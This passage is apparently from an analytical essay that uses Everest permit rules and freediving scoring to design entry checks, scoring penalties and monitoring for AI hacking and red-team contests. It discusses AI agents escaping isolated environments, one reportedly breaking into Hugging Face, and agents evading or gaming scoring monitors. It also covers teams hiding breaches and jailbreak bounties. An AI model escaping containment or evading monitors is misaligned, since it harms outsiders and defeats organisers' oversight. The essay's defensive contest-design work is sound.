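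This weakens the case for the bill, but it isn't conclusive. The database records only earlier climbs in Nepal or on its border, so a person who had climbed Denali and several Andean peaks counts as inexperienced. It also counts an attempt on any listed peak as experience, whereas the bill requires a successful climb above 7,000 metres. Both problems would tend to hide any benefit.

The number of deaths is also small, about 34 if 1% of the 3,408 climbers died. Even if experience halved a climber's risk, a comparison this size would have less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The study makes a large benefit from general Nepalese experience unlikely, but a rule could still prevent some deaths without a detectable effect in these figures.

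Age predicted death much better. Among climbers aged 60 or over, 4.1% died, compared with 0.9% of younger ones. Of the spring deaths since 1990 whose cause Huey and colleagues could identify, 68% were from illness, exhaustion or cold and 26% from falls. The bill would also require a medical certificate issued within the past month. That requirement fits the causes of death more closely than the 7,000-metre peak requirement does, but nobody has tested whether it would help.

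Photographs of queues near Everest's summit make the case for limiting crowds look stronger than it is. On 23 May 2019, 396 people set out for the top. That season, 1.0% of climbers who attempted the summit on the two most crowded days died, compared with 1.2% on the other days, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 2018, nobody died on a summit attempt. Huey and colleagues treat this analysis, which covers only two seasons, as a first look. Climbers crowd onto days with good weather, which may have offset the danger of queuing.

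An experience rule would still reduce deaths on Everest, because fewer people would climb. About 70% of climbers who received Nepalese permits between 2015 and 2019 had not reached the top of any Nepalese peak before. If half of today's clients stayed away and the death rate remained the same, half as many clients would die, but those who climbed would be no safer. Nepal could achieve the same reduction more simply by capping the number of climbers, and then debate openly how many the mountain can take.

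### Whether the announcement caused a rush, and where the risk went

Before the new rule was approved, guiding companies were already using it to sell Everest climbs for the coming spring, as Arnette complained in February 2026. The same month, ExplorersWeb's *New Everest Regulations* reported that the rules were close to becoming national law, which gave people who had not climbed a 7,000-metre peak a reason to go while they still could. The record number of permits followed, despite a 36% fee increase.

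That is consistent with a rush, but China had also closed its side of the mountain to foreigners at short notice, which would have sent some climbers to Nepal. Demand was already high in April 2025, when a Nepalese official expected at least 500 permits that season. Arnette thinks the proposal may have brought inexperienced people to the mountain early, but adds, "There's no way to know." An organiser can prevent such a rush by bringing a stricter entry rule into force on the day it is announced and applying it to teams that have already signed up.

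The rule may also have moved risk to the qualifying peaks. Guides promoted Himlung heavily as a way to qualify. On 27 September 2026 an avalanche buried tents at its base camp, and by the next day officials had counted at least four dead and 12 missing, according to IANS's *Nepal* (2026). Xinhua's *Several people missing after avalanche hits Himlung base camp in Nepal* (2026) reports that the tents held Nepali guides and support staff preparing for the climbing season.

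Nobody has shown that those workers were there because of the bill. Himlung already had commercial expeditions, and the avalanche came during severe weather. But climbers on smaller mountains get less help when something goes wrong. Everest Chronicle's *Unequal summits* contrasts the doctors, helicopters and oxygen on Everest with neglect and slow rescues elsewhere. Sending beginners to prove themselves on those mountains could lead to deaths that an Everest death count would not include.

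AI organisers could easily make this mistake, for example by limiting a hacking contest to teams that have already found a flaw in widely used software. Newcomers would then have a reason to run their agents against real websites, without isolation or supervision, to earn a place. A qualifying test should run on the organiser's own machines, with protections at least as good as those of the contest.

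### What entry checks can do in an AI contest

Everest's experience rule is meant to screen out people who are likely to hurt themselves. Organizers of an AI contest need to screen out people who might hurt others, and skill can make those people more dangerous. The entrant most able to win a hacking contest may also be the most able to use the winning attack on a hospital, so a test of hacking skill will keep out beginners but admit a competent criminal.

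An identity check guards a little better against bad intentions, because entrants who have given their real names know that the organiser can report a crime or exclude them from later events. It also makes it harder for one person to enter through several accounts. It won't stop someone with bad intentions and a clean record, and it will keep out some honest hackers who work under pseudonyms and won't give them up for a prize.

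The most useful skill to test is a team's control of its agent, which OpenAI lost in the Hugging Face break-in. An organiser can build a practice environment with an exit that leads only to a decoy server, forbid agents to use the exit, and see which ones do. The organiser can also order each team to shut its agent down and time the response. Neither test requires a team to have broken into anything before.

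Caps reduce the overall risk by giving fewer chances for something to go wrong. If one run in 10,000 ends in an escape, the example contest's 4,000 runs carry a 33% chance of at least one. Admitting 20 teams instead of 40 lowers that to 18%, if each team keeps the same number of runs. If the organiser instead allows each of the 20 teams eight runs a day, the total returns to 4,000 and the cap achieves nothing. A limit on runs is therefore more important than a limit on teams, and could sensibly be set at the number staff can properly monitor. One of the amendments to Nepal's bill similarly ties the number of permits to each mountain's capacity, weather and likely congestion.

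Another amendment would auction those permits. In a contest, an auction or a high entry fee would favour the best-funded developers without testing whether they can control their agents. A lottery among the teams that pass the checks is fairer and keeps some variety among the entrants.

Confidentiality terms restrict what entrants may do with what they learn. In July 2025, OpenAI opened a biology bug bounty for its ChatGPT agent, offering to pay people who reported faults. The company invited specialists it had already vetted and considered applications from others. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the agent to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers. A non-disclosure agreement covered the prompts, the agent's replies and the findings.

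This kind of agreement helps most against carelessness, such as a researcher posting a successful prompt online to show it off. It does much less against someone who wanted the answers from the start, so OpenAI also had to rely on its choice of testers. Overly broad terms can also do harm. An entrant who finds a flaw in software that hospitals use should be free to tell the people who can repair it, even if the organiser is slow or wants to keep it quiet.

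### Project Glasswing as an entry rule

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Although this wasn't a contest, Anthropic still had to decide whom to trust with a dangerous ability. It chose organisations that had software to repair, which is a different basis from the one a hacking competition uses to select entrants.

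That is a good principle for any event likely to produce working attacks on current software. A company that maintains a program has the motive and the means to fix its flaws, and it already has the source code, so giving it a better tool for finding flaws adds less to the danger than giving the tool to a stranger. The weakness is in the selection, because small volunteer projects are easier to overlook than a large company and may support as much important software.

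It is hard to judge how much protection the restriction provided. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Restricting access to a model that is better at exploiting flaws makes sense even if it is barely better at finding them, because attackers can use publicly known flaws that many organisations haven't fixed. But if the model did not help defenders find many new flaws, they would have gained less than the programme's purpose suggests.

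The head start also lasted only about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November the company had turned the arrangement into two tiers, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* as two versions of a single underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

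Organisers can copy this arrangement more easily than the original restriction. They can run an open event with protected models and harmless tasks, and a smaller one that gives vetted people access to whatever is too dangerous for the open event. Gray Swan already divides its contests in much the same way. Organisers then have to justify only the extra danger the vetted event creates, and people who fail the vetting can still compete in the open one.

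### The case against vetting

Vetting reduces the number of testers and makes them more alike. People with university posts, security jobs and published work tend to know the same techniques, so they may all miss the same fault. A teenager with no credentials who has spent a year getting chatbots to break their rules might find it quickly.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping with weapons, give this objection some support. In the first test, 183 active participants in an invitation-only bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking the filters, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for about a week, and 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

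The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the filters between the two tests. The invited group tested a first version that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the public attacked a more usable one. The public group was also larger and spent somewhat more hours on the attack. Still, an organiser who relied on the invited group alone might have been too confident.

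Vetting entrants can lower the chance of finding a fault by reducing the number of people looking, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an open contest attracts 400 people who each have a 1% chance of finding a particular fault. The chance that at least one finds it is about 98%. If a vetted contest has 40 people, each three times as likely to succeed, the chance is about 70%, and the organiser would need about 132 such people to match the open contest. These figures assume that the testers' chances are independent. People with similar training tend to miss the same faults, so the vetted group would probably do worse than 70%.

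Suppose that one applicant in 200 would misuse what they learned, and that vetting reduces this to one in 2,000. The open contest has about an 87% chance of admitting at least one such person, and the vetted contest about 2%. Whether that reduction justifies a lower chance of finding the fault depends on what the person would learn. The organiser should let anyone enter if the contest would only teach them how to make a chatbot swear. But if they could learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the harm from a single bad entrant could outweigh the value of everything the contest finds.

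So the objection is a strong reason not to vet every contest, but it does little to show that dangerous ones should be open to everyone. The organiser of a dangerous event can recover some of the lost variety by inviting people who did well in open contests, whatever their qualifications, and by accepting applicants who have references but no institution behind them. Checking who people are excludes fewer useful testers than requiring a degree or a job title. The organiser can also run the event for longer or invite several separate groups, since the limit of 40 people is a choice.

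### An entry rule for the example contest

The example contest uses old software with repaired flaws, so most of what its teams learn should be of limited use to a criminal. That argues for a fairly open door. The remaining dangers are an agent that gets out of its isolated copy and an attack that turns out to work on current software. The rule could read as follows:

1. Every team gives the names of its members, and the organiser checks their identities. Nobody may belong to two teams, and no team may sell or transfer its place.
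2. In the 30 days before the contest, each agent completes 20 practice runs on the organiser's machines. If it takes the forbidden way out to the decoy server, the team is out of this edition. The team must also shut its agent down within one minute of an order to do so.
3. A team that changes its agent's underlying model or tools after the practice runs must repeat them before competing.
4. The organiser admits at most 40 teams, with four runs a day each. If more than 40 pass the checks, it draws lots. Past success in attacking real systems earns no advantage.
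5. Teams may not share a working attack until the organiser has tested it on a sealed copy of the current software. If it works there, they may discuss it only with the organiser and the software's makers until the makers have released a repair.
6. Any change to these rules takes effect on the day the organiser announces it, for every team.

The 30-day window is based on the medical certificate in Nepal's bill. The third rule is there because a team can replace an agent's model overnight, so the agent's abilities can change much faster than a climber's. The ban on selling places is similar to a provision in the bill that would stop climbers from passing a paid permit to someone else.

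Twenty practice runs are enough to catch an agent that escapes often, but they can miss one that escapes rarely. An agent that escaped in 5% of its runs would have about a 36% chance of passing. If an agent never escaped in the twenty runs, the organiser could conclude with 95% confidence only that it escapes in fewer than about 14% of runs. A more capable agent might also recognise the decoy and behave well until the contest began. The organiser therefore can't relax the isolation or the monitoring just because every team has passed.

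The rule would also exclude some good entrants. A hacker who won't reveal a name can't compete, and a small team may not have time to repeat the practice runs after switching models. The organiser could help such hackers enter by letting a trusted outside body check identities and pass on only a confirmation. The organiser would then not hold the hacker's name, but someone could still trace the person after a crime. To help small teams, the organiser could offer practice runs every day of the final month.

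## Scoring so that crossing the limit loses, and what freediving shows

After admitting 40 teams, the organiser of the example contest has to decide what earns points. If the rules cover only entry, a team whose agent breaks out of its isolated copy on day 3 keeps the points from that run and may win because of them. Under the stricter rules of competitive freediving, a diver who goes deeper than everyone else but then passes out at the surface scores nothing.

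### How judges score a dive

Before a freediving depth competition, each diver announces a target depth. Staff fix a plate at that depth on a weighted rope, and the diver has to bring back a tag from it. Under the 2020 *Competition Rules and Regulations* of AIDA, one of the sport's two international federations, a dive earns one point per metre, with nothing extra for going past the announced depth. A cord attaches the diver to the rope, and a stopper near the plate keeps the diver from going much further. A diver who turns back early earns points only for the depth reached, minus one point for each metre short of the target and one for the missing tag.

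Safety divers, who are also holding their breath, meet the competitor on the way up. Alert Diver's *Ensuring Safety in Freediving Competitions*, by AIDA's medical officer and a championship safety chief, describes the usual arrangement, in which the deepest safety diver waits at between a quarter and a third of the target depth, another waits about ten metres higher, and one more stands by. If the competitor gets into trouble below the safety divers' reach, staff can haul up the rope with the competitor attached.

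After surfacing, the diver has 15 seconds to take off any mask or nose clip, make an OK sign and say "I'm OK", in that order. Freedivers call this the surface protocol, and AIDA uses it to test whether the diver's brain has had enough oxygen. Judges then show a white card for full points, a yellow card for points with deductions, or a red card for zero. A blackout (loss of consciousness from lack of oxygen) or help from a safety diver always earns a red card. AIDA's *Competition Rules and Regulations* (2023) kept the same sequence and time limit, while CMAS, the other federation, allows 20 seconds.

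The women's competition at the CMAS world championship on 18 August 2026 shows how the scoring works. According to Kleshchevnikova, in *2026 CMAS World Championship Freediving Depth*, two women announced dives to 121 metres. Nataliia Zharkova reached that depth but lost consciousness for several seconds at the surface, and scored zero. Alessia Zecchini turned back at 114 metres, lost eight points in penalties and took silver with 106 points. Kateryna Sadurska won with a clean dive to 108 metres.

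### A rule older than the death people link it with

Judges were disqualifying freedivers for signs of oxygen shortage long before Nicholas Mevoli, an American diver, died at a competition in the Bahamas in November 2013. His death therefore did not prompt the rule that a blackout scores zero.

Lindholm (2006), in *Loss of Motor Control and/or Loss of Consciousness during Breath-Hold Competitions*, reviewed results from six major competitions held in 1998 and from 2001 to 2004. Judges disqualified about 10% of 601 static breath-holds, in which the diver floats face down in a pool, and 11% of 596 constant-weight dives, in which the diver swims down and up beside a rope. He found no reports of deaths or permanent injuries from these competitions.

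The rule was therefore also in force before the best-known earlier death, that of Audrey Mestre in 2002. She was attempting a record in "no limits" diving, in which a weighted sled carries the diver down, and the bag that should have lifted her back up did not inflate. A zero for blacking out would not have saved her, because her equipment failed. AIDA no longer approves that kind of dive.

The zero score probably came from what divers meant by completing a dive, since a diver who has to be rescued has not come back unaided. AI organisers can apply the same reasoning before an accident happens. If the agent leaves its isolated copy during a run, the run does not count as a successful attack on that copy.

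### What changed after Mevoli died

Two days before his last dive, Mevoli injured his lungs while trying for an American record. Pressure at depth causes this injury, called a lung squeeze, and its usual signs are blood and shortness of breath. On the last dive he twice broke off his descent but turned back down to finish it, according to Michigan Public's *Some Competitors Say Free-Diving Needs A Safety Sea Change*. He lost consciousness shortly after surfacing, and doctors could not revive him.

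The existing rule did little about this danger. A diver with damaged lungs can surface, complete the protocol, get a white card and dive again the next day.

Organisers of the next competition, at Dahab in Egypt, asked divers not to compete if they had suffered a squeeze in the past month. They also limited how far divers could try to exceed their personal records. AIDA set up a working group, and its president, Kimmo Lahtinen, expected it to recommend similar changes. A forum thread, *AIDA International New Freediving Competition Rules for 2015*, records that a revision followed, and one diver who had read the revised rules thought they would make athletes safer.

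By 2020, AIDA's rulebook addressed each of the concerns about Mevoli's dives. Divers could announce a depth no more than five metres deeper than they had reached in the previous three months. Judges disqualified anyone who started to ascend and then went down again. A diver with a minor build-up of fluid in the lungs had to rest for at least two days and could not announce a deeper dive on returning. Anyone who coughed up blood could not dive until a medic confirmed recovery. These rules fit Mevoli's case so closely that they were probably a response to it, although AIDA may not have adopted them all at once.

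From January 2019, AIDA's *Competition Rules Update* made a medical check compulsory after any blackout or pressure injury that officials saw. It also introduced a four-step severity scale for blackouts, from mild to extremely severe. A diver who had a mild blackout could not dive again that day, and a diver whose blackout was in either of the two worst grades was out of the competition.

After more than 20 years of giving divers zero for a blackout, AIDA concluded that a zero was not always enough. Its committees decided against excluding a diver for every blackout, partly because bad conditions or poor organisation can contribute to one. They believed that the surface protocol already encouraged divers to announce cautious depths. But they thought that a blackout more than ten metres down, or a second blackout, could show such poor self-assessment that the diver should face further consequences.

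### Whether fewer divers black out

*Trends in competitive freediving accidents* (Allinger, Melikhov and Lemaître, 2024) has the largest count of blackouts. It covers all 38,789 starts at 988 AIDA competitions from 2019 to 2023, with blackouts in 3.31%. It compares this with 10–11% at the earlier competitions, so the rate appears to have fallen by two-thirds.

The earlier figure, however, also includes divers who stayed conscious but lost control of their movements, with signs such as spasms, confusion or slurred speech. From 2002 the judges recorded the two conditions separately, so it is possible to compare blackouts alone:

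| | Major championships, 2002–2004 | All AIDA competitions, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Static breath-holds | 1.1% of 355 | 3.13% |
| Constant-weight dives | 6.1% of 344 | 2.21% |

Blackouts nearly tripled in one discipline and fell by almost two-thirds in the other. Neither change is probably due to chance, even though the early static figure is based on only four blackouts. Judges gave a zero for a blackout in both periods, so that rule can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

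Limits on announced depth could have made constant-weight dives safer, but the samples also differ. The early one covers only major championships, where strong divers were probably close to their limits, while the later one includes hundreds of smaller events. Blackouts may also have been counted differently. In one passage, Allinger and colleagues say their 3.31% includes some divers who failed the surface protocol through loss of motor control, which would overstate the later blackout rate. Their separate figures for surface and underwater blackouts also add up to more than the total.

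The later figures also don't show whether the 2019 rules helped, because the data start in 2019. The average rate across the depth disciplines was 4.2% that year and 5.0% in 2023, fluctuating in between.

The figures do show that many breaches still happen when a breach scores zero. The rate also varies widely under the same rule. Divers blacked out in 6.8% of constant-weight dives without fins, about three times the rate with fins. If AI agents broke out as often as freedivers black out, the example contest's 4,000 runs would produce about 132 breaches. Freediving can tolerate such a rate because three safety divers are waiting and most people wake up within seconds, but an organiser can't reverse a breach once an agent has copied a hospital's files.

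### Injuries that divers hide

Medics recorded lung squeezes in 47 of the 12,386 depth starts that Allinger and colleagues examined, or 0.38%. The true rate is probably higher, because medics often miss mild cases and divers keep quiet about them for fear of disqualification. Allinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to a quarter of freedivers reported symptoms after repeated dives, and a fifth had coughed up blood. Those figures count people rather than dives, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

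Freedivers knew about squeezes before Mevoli's death. *Adverse events in competitive breath-hold diving* (2006) lists 35 incidents at a world championship with 57 participants, including cases of coughing blood and of fluid in the lungs. In 2013 judges and safety divers told Michigan Public about athletes who surfaced, posed for the camera and then ducked behind a buoy to spit out blood. Trubridge (2025), in *Freediving is under pressure*, complains that some divers still treat squeezes as routine, and quotes one who wrote that the next day is "usually good to go". The article is an opinion piece, and Trubridge is a diver in a bitter dispute with the people he criticises, but the quotation supports his point.

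A diver can't hide a blackout from a nearby judge, but can hide a squeeze because it happens inside the chest. A diver who reports a squeeze may miss the rest of the competition. Lahtinen warned in 2013 that stricter rules could make competitors lie to judges and medical staff, or drive the sport underground. The warning is reasonable, but divers were already hiding squeezes when the rules were looser. Any disadvantage to reporting will discourage some people unless hiding is worse for them.

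AIDA requires a medical check only when officials see an injury, so a diver can avoid it by spitting blood out of sight behind a buoy. Medics could examine everyone after every deep dive, which would take more staff but would stop penalising divers who admit to an injury. Maxim Iskander, who withdrew at Dahab after spitting a little blood, had a strong reason to be honest because his own life was at risk, but a team whose agent has broken into a stranger's server does not have that reason.

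### The injuries at the 2025 championship

On 6 September 2025, Andrey Matveenko dived to 126 metres in official training at the CMAS world championship in Greece. On his way up, he blacked out about 15 metres below the surface. Alert Diver's *Depth and DCI* reports that he quickly regained consciousness and gave an OK sign, so two of the three safety divers left him. He then became paralysed on his right side and lost consciousness again. CMAS described a deep blackout with fluid in the lungs and suspected decompression sickness, an injury caused by gas bubbles that form as pressure falls. Another diver, Davide Carrera, had suspected decompression sickness at about the same time and recovered.

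Matveenko waited about 15 hours for treatment in a pressure chamber according to CMAS, or 21 hours according to Molchanovs' *2025 CMAS World Championship Freediving Depth*. The local organising committee denied failing to prepare and said it had alerted the hospitals and the pressure chamber in Athens weeks before. Sportalsub's *CMAS Outdoor World Freediving Championships 2025* reports that six athletes withdrew from the championship over safety.

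Matveenko died on 11 November 2025. Kleshchevnikova gives no cause, and nobody has shown publicly that the dive killed him. An Alert Diver article published before then described Mevoli's death as the last in competition. It also mentions Stephen Keenan, a safety diver who died in 2017 during a dive outside competition. Counting only deaths on scored dives would leave out both Matveenko and Keenan.

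Three details of the accident matter for AI contests. The threat of a zero could not have discouraged the dive, because training dives earn no points. The announced depth did not look reckless, since Matveenko had once reached 134 metres. He also seemed well when he gave the OK sign. Similarly, an organiser who checks an agent's run as soon as it ends may miss a program that the agent left behind to act later.

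The organiser can also cause a breach. In 2015 a depth marker fell off the rope unnoticed before a record attempt by Guillaume Néry, according to Molchanovs' *35th AIDA Freediving World Championship*. Staff set the rope at 139 metres instead of 129. Trubridge writes that Néry blacked out, suffered a lung squeeze and never returned to competition, and that staff at the same venue made the same mistake in training ten years later. An announced target protects a diver only if staff measure the rope correctly. In an AI contest, the organiser should void a run if faulty isolation let the agent out, but should not penalise the team further.

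### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a careful run in the example contest earns 10 points. A riskier run earns 14 if it stays within the limit, but with probability $p$ it breaches the limit and the organiser gives it zero. The risky run earns $14(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 10 as long as $p$ is below $4/14$, or about 29%. A team that breached in a quarter of its risky runs would still average 10.5 points per run.

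To deter smaller risks, the organiser has to take away points from other runs as well. If $F$ is this further penalty and $q$ is the chance that the organiser detects a breach, the risky run is worth less than the careful one when

$$F > \frac{4}{pq} - 14$$

If the organiser catches every breach and the chance of a breach is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 66 points, which is nearly the score from seven careful runs. If the organiser catches only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 146 points. The last column of the table shows how much smaller the penalty can be if the organiser limits the value of a risky run to 10.5 points.

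| Chance of a breach per risky run | Every breach detected | Half detected | Every breach detected, risky run worth 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none needed | 13 | none needed |
| 10% | 26 | 66 | none needed |
| 5% | 66 | 146 | none needed |
| 1% | 386 | 786 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 3,986 | 7,986 | 490 |

Organizers can't collect the penalties in the bottom row in the first two cases, because a careful team earns only about 1,000 points in its 100 runs. Disqualification doesn't always deter teams either. If a team loses its entire score after one breach, taking the risk in all 100 runs still raises its expected score when the chance of a breach is below about 0.34% per run. At 0.3%, if all 40 teams took the risk, about ten would have a breach before the end.

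So points can't deter an escape that happens once in a thousand runs, but they can deter more common behaviour that tends to come before it, such as an agent's attempt to make a forbidden connection that the isolation blocks. If a reckless agent makes such attempts in 5% of its runs, a penalty of 70 points per attempt is enough to make recklessness lower its average score. Freediving judges similarly penalise the blackout rather than the drowning that might follow.

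Most teams care about winning, but these sums assume that they care about their average score. Suppose a team needs 14 points from its last run to take the prize, and a careful run would leave it second with no prize. A zero would leave it no worse off, so voiding the run won't deter it, however likely a breach is. AIDA's committees noticed the same problem at world championships, where divers tend to announce cautious depths at the start and ambitious ones at the end. A team in thirtieth place may feel from the second week onwards that it has nothing to lose.

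The organiser can give such teams something to lose by setting aside part of the prize money for good conduct. Paying $1,000 at the end to every team with no breaches costs at most $40,000 and gives even a team with no hope of winning a reason to be careful. A deposit would have much the same effect but would keep out teams that can't afford it. Threatening to suspend teams from later contests can also help, if they want to enter them.

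### Targets, checks and caps in an AI contest

An AI organiser can borrow freediving's announced depth fairly directly. Before each run, a team would name the task its agent will attempt and the tools it will use. The organiser would give the agent access only to what that task needs, and would award no points for anything the agent achieved beyond the task. Advance notice also lets the organiser put more staff on the difficult runs. AIDA collects divers' planned depths at world championships for the same purpose.

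An AI contest can also adapt the five-metre limit on progress. A team might be allowed to choose a task that would take a skilled human at most a quarter longer than the longest task its agent has completed without a breach. This would stop a team from moving straight to the hardest task on the last day. AIDA relies on divers to certify their recent dives, whereas the organiser of an AI contest would have the records of every run. The limit would slow down a very capable agent that is also well behaved, so the organiser should use the practice runs to set the starting level.

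Organisers should not copy freediving's penalty for turning early. When Zecchini turned at 114 metres, she could expect 106 points. If she had gone on to the plate, she would have earned 121 for a clean dive and zero for a blackout, so continuing would have scored more on average unless her chance of failing was above about 12%. Without the penalty, that threshold would have been about 6%. The penalty encourages divers to announce depths they can reach, but it also gives a diver who feels unwell a reason to continue. A team that stops its agent because something looks wrong should keep the points for what the agent has already finished.

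Teams also need to see when something looks wrong. AIDA bars divers from carrying a device that measures their heart rate or blood oxygen during a dive. AI organisers should instead encourage teams to watch their agents as closely as they can.

Checking each run before it counts is the most important of these rules, because the others depend on it. An agent's statement that it kept to the rules is much weaker evidence than a diver's "I'm OK", which at least shows that the diver can speak. The organiser should instead require that, at the end of a run, the agent stops when ordered to and the record of its network connections is complete and shows no forbidden contact. The score would stay provisional for a day or so while staff look for delayed effects. Freediving judges also revise their decisions, and in August 2026 they changed one red card to yellow and one yellow card to red after watching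 the video again.

AIDA gives the diver the benefit of the doubt, which is fair when the diver bears most of the risk. In an AI contest the risk falls on strangers, so a run with missing records should score nothing. If the organiser lost the records, the team should get another run. The check should also focus on signs of real danger. Before 2019, some divers who were well got red cards for making the OK sign with the wrong fingers, and AIDA later relaxed the rule. An organiser who voids runs because an agent's software looked for a routine update will soon face pressure to drop the check.

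A cap on the score reduces the temptation to take risks. If no task counts for more than ten hours of skilled work, a team gains nothing by showing that its agent can do a 40-hour task. In the table, even a 5% chance of a breach is enough to deter a risky run worth only 10.5 points, without any further penalty. But a cap works only where risk would let an agent score above it. If careful agents reach a 10-point cap in 70% of their runs and reckless ones in 98%, they average 7 and 9.8 points. Recklessness then has the same 40% advantage as before, and voiding still deters it only when the chance of a breach is above about 29%.

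A drawback of caps is that several of the best teams may tie. Breaking ties by speed would reward haste. AIDA breaks them in favour of the diver whose result was closest to the announced depth. An AI contest could likewise favour the team whose result was closest to the one it announced, which would reward the team that best understands what its agent can do.

Some AI contests already use parts of this approach. ARC Prize makes competitors release their code and methods before it gives them official scores. In its reasoning contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it worked in every one of several test cases. OpenAI's biology bounty offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten questions and nothing more for an eleventh, so it had both a fixed target and a cap. These rules establish whether a result is genuine or limit what it can earn. To prevent harm to outsiders,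 an organiser also has to check how the entrant got the result.

### Penalising breaches without teaching teams to hide them

A large penalty gives a team a reason to keep quiet about an escape. Suppose an agent escapes during a 14-point run and the team knows it. If the team reports the escape, it loses those 14 points plus a 70-point penalty, or 84 in all. If it says nothing, it keeps its points unless the organiser finds out. If the penalty for hiding an escape is small, most teams would do better to say nothing.

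The organiser can change this by making the penalty for a hidden breach much larger than the penalty for a reported one. Suppose a team caught hiding an escape forfeits all its points, about 1,000. Teams then lose fewer points on average by reporting, as long as the organiser would discover at least 8% of hidden escapes. That detection rate is modest, but the organiser has to achieve it and convince the teams that it has. Setting up decoy servers and publishing how many test escapes the monitoring caught would help to convince them.

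One objection is that a person who admits to a breach is still penalized. Waiving the penalty entirely would bring in more reports, but teams could then be reckless without penalty as long as they admitted it afterwards. A reported escape should therefore carry the same penalty as a blocked attempt, so that a team whose agent has escaped has no reason to pretend that it only tried.

Teams may also fail to report a breach because they don't know about it. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in until days afterwards. The deadline for reporting should run from when the team learns of the breach, and the organiser should not treat slowness as dishonesty without evidence. Because teams can miss breaches, the organiser has to rely mainly on its own logs to detect them.

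AI contests also have a problem that freediving lacks. Teams will adjust their agents between runs and keep the versions that score well. If the score depends on what the organiser's monitor flags, some of those versions will behave safely and others will behave unsafely without being flagged, even if no one on the team intends this. Some agents may also look for the monitor's weaknesses themselves, much as OpenAI's targeted the scorer.

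As a precaution, the organiser can run a second monitor that doesn't affect scores and hide its results from the teams during the contest. If the scoring monitor flags fewer runs over time but the second monitor does not, the agents are probably learning to evade the first. The organiser should still not use the second monitor for scoring, because the teams would start adjusting to it too. If the second monitor catches a serious escape, the organiser will have to act on it, even though doing so reveals the monitor.

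Scoring needs the same care when a team discovers that its attack on an old program also works on the current version, which puts the contest at its harm limit. If the organiser voided the run, the next team to make such a discovery would have a reason to hide it. The organiser should instead give the first team the normal points for the old program, nothing extra for the new flaw, and a penalty only if it shares or uses the attack.

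### Points for the example contest

Put together, the rules for a run could look like this:

| What happens | What the team scores |
|---|---|
| The agent completes the announced task and the records are clean | The task's points, up to 10 |
| The team stops the agent early | Points for what the agent finished, with no deduction |
| The agent does more than it announced, inside its own copy | Points for the announced task only |
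| The attack also works on current software, and the team hands it over | The task's normal points |
| Records are missing | Zero, with a new run if the organiser lost them |
| The agent attempts a forbidden connection and the isolation blocks it | Zero, and 70 points off the total |
| The agent gets out and the team reports it within an hour of learning of it | Zero, and 70 points off the total |
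| The team hides a breach, or shares or uses a working attack on current software | Zero for the whole contest |

Any of the last three outcomes would also cost the team its $1,000 for good conduct. The penalties would apply in practice runs held during the contest, where a score of zero would otherwise have no consequence. If staff stop a run by mistake, the team should be allowed to repeat it, because staff may hesitate to step in when a false alarm would ruin a team's score.

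Seventy points is a severe penalty for a single blocked connection, and some blocked connections will be innocent. Teams can find most of the innocent ones during the 20 practice runs before the contest, when trying to connect to anything other than the decoy carries no penalty. The figure also assumes that reckless agents make forbidden attempts in about 5% of their runs, which is a guess. If the practice runs suggest a rate of 2%, the penalty should be more than 186 points, and the organiser should announce it before the first scored run.

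Points affect the agents only through the teams that run them. A team can respond by choosing a more careful model, giving it clearer instructions or stopping it sooner. But the agent may be pursuing something other than points, so somebody still has to be able to stop a run while it is happening, however carefully the organiser sets the scoring.

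## Running the event and deciding when to stop it

Penalties take effect only after a run, so they can't stop an agent that is already attacking a stranger's server. With 160 runs a day, the organiser of the example contest needs controls that keep agents inside their copies, people watching for failures, and a rule for when to stop the contest. Past contests provide many useful examples of controls but few of stopping rules.

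### How past contests limited what could go wrong

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Gray Swan held what was then the largest public red-team competition for AI agents. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent was tricked into sending it. Using simulated tools probably protected outsiders better than any rule for entrants could have.

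Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists the other limits. Entrants could have only one account each, had to write every attack by hand and had to keep them private until 30 days after the event. The models appeared under false names, and anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification. Experts from AISI and its US counterpart calibrated the automated judges and decided appeals. Most of these rules kept the contest fair, and none set a level of harm at which the organisers would stop it.

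Gray Swan (2025) divided $171,800 among 161 people. The top five tied on 924 successes, the number an entrant would get by breaking 21 models in all 44 scenarios, and speed decided their order. The number of successes no longer separated the best entrants, but they had not necessarily run out of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* shows that in a later Gray Swan contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so an organiser who waits for successful attacks to stop may never end the contest.

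Gray Swan repeated that contest several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bounty for hijacking agents in the software that customers use. Developers learn more from testing the real product, but the organiser then has to keep the agents' tools from reaching real accounts.

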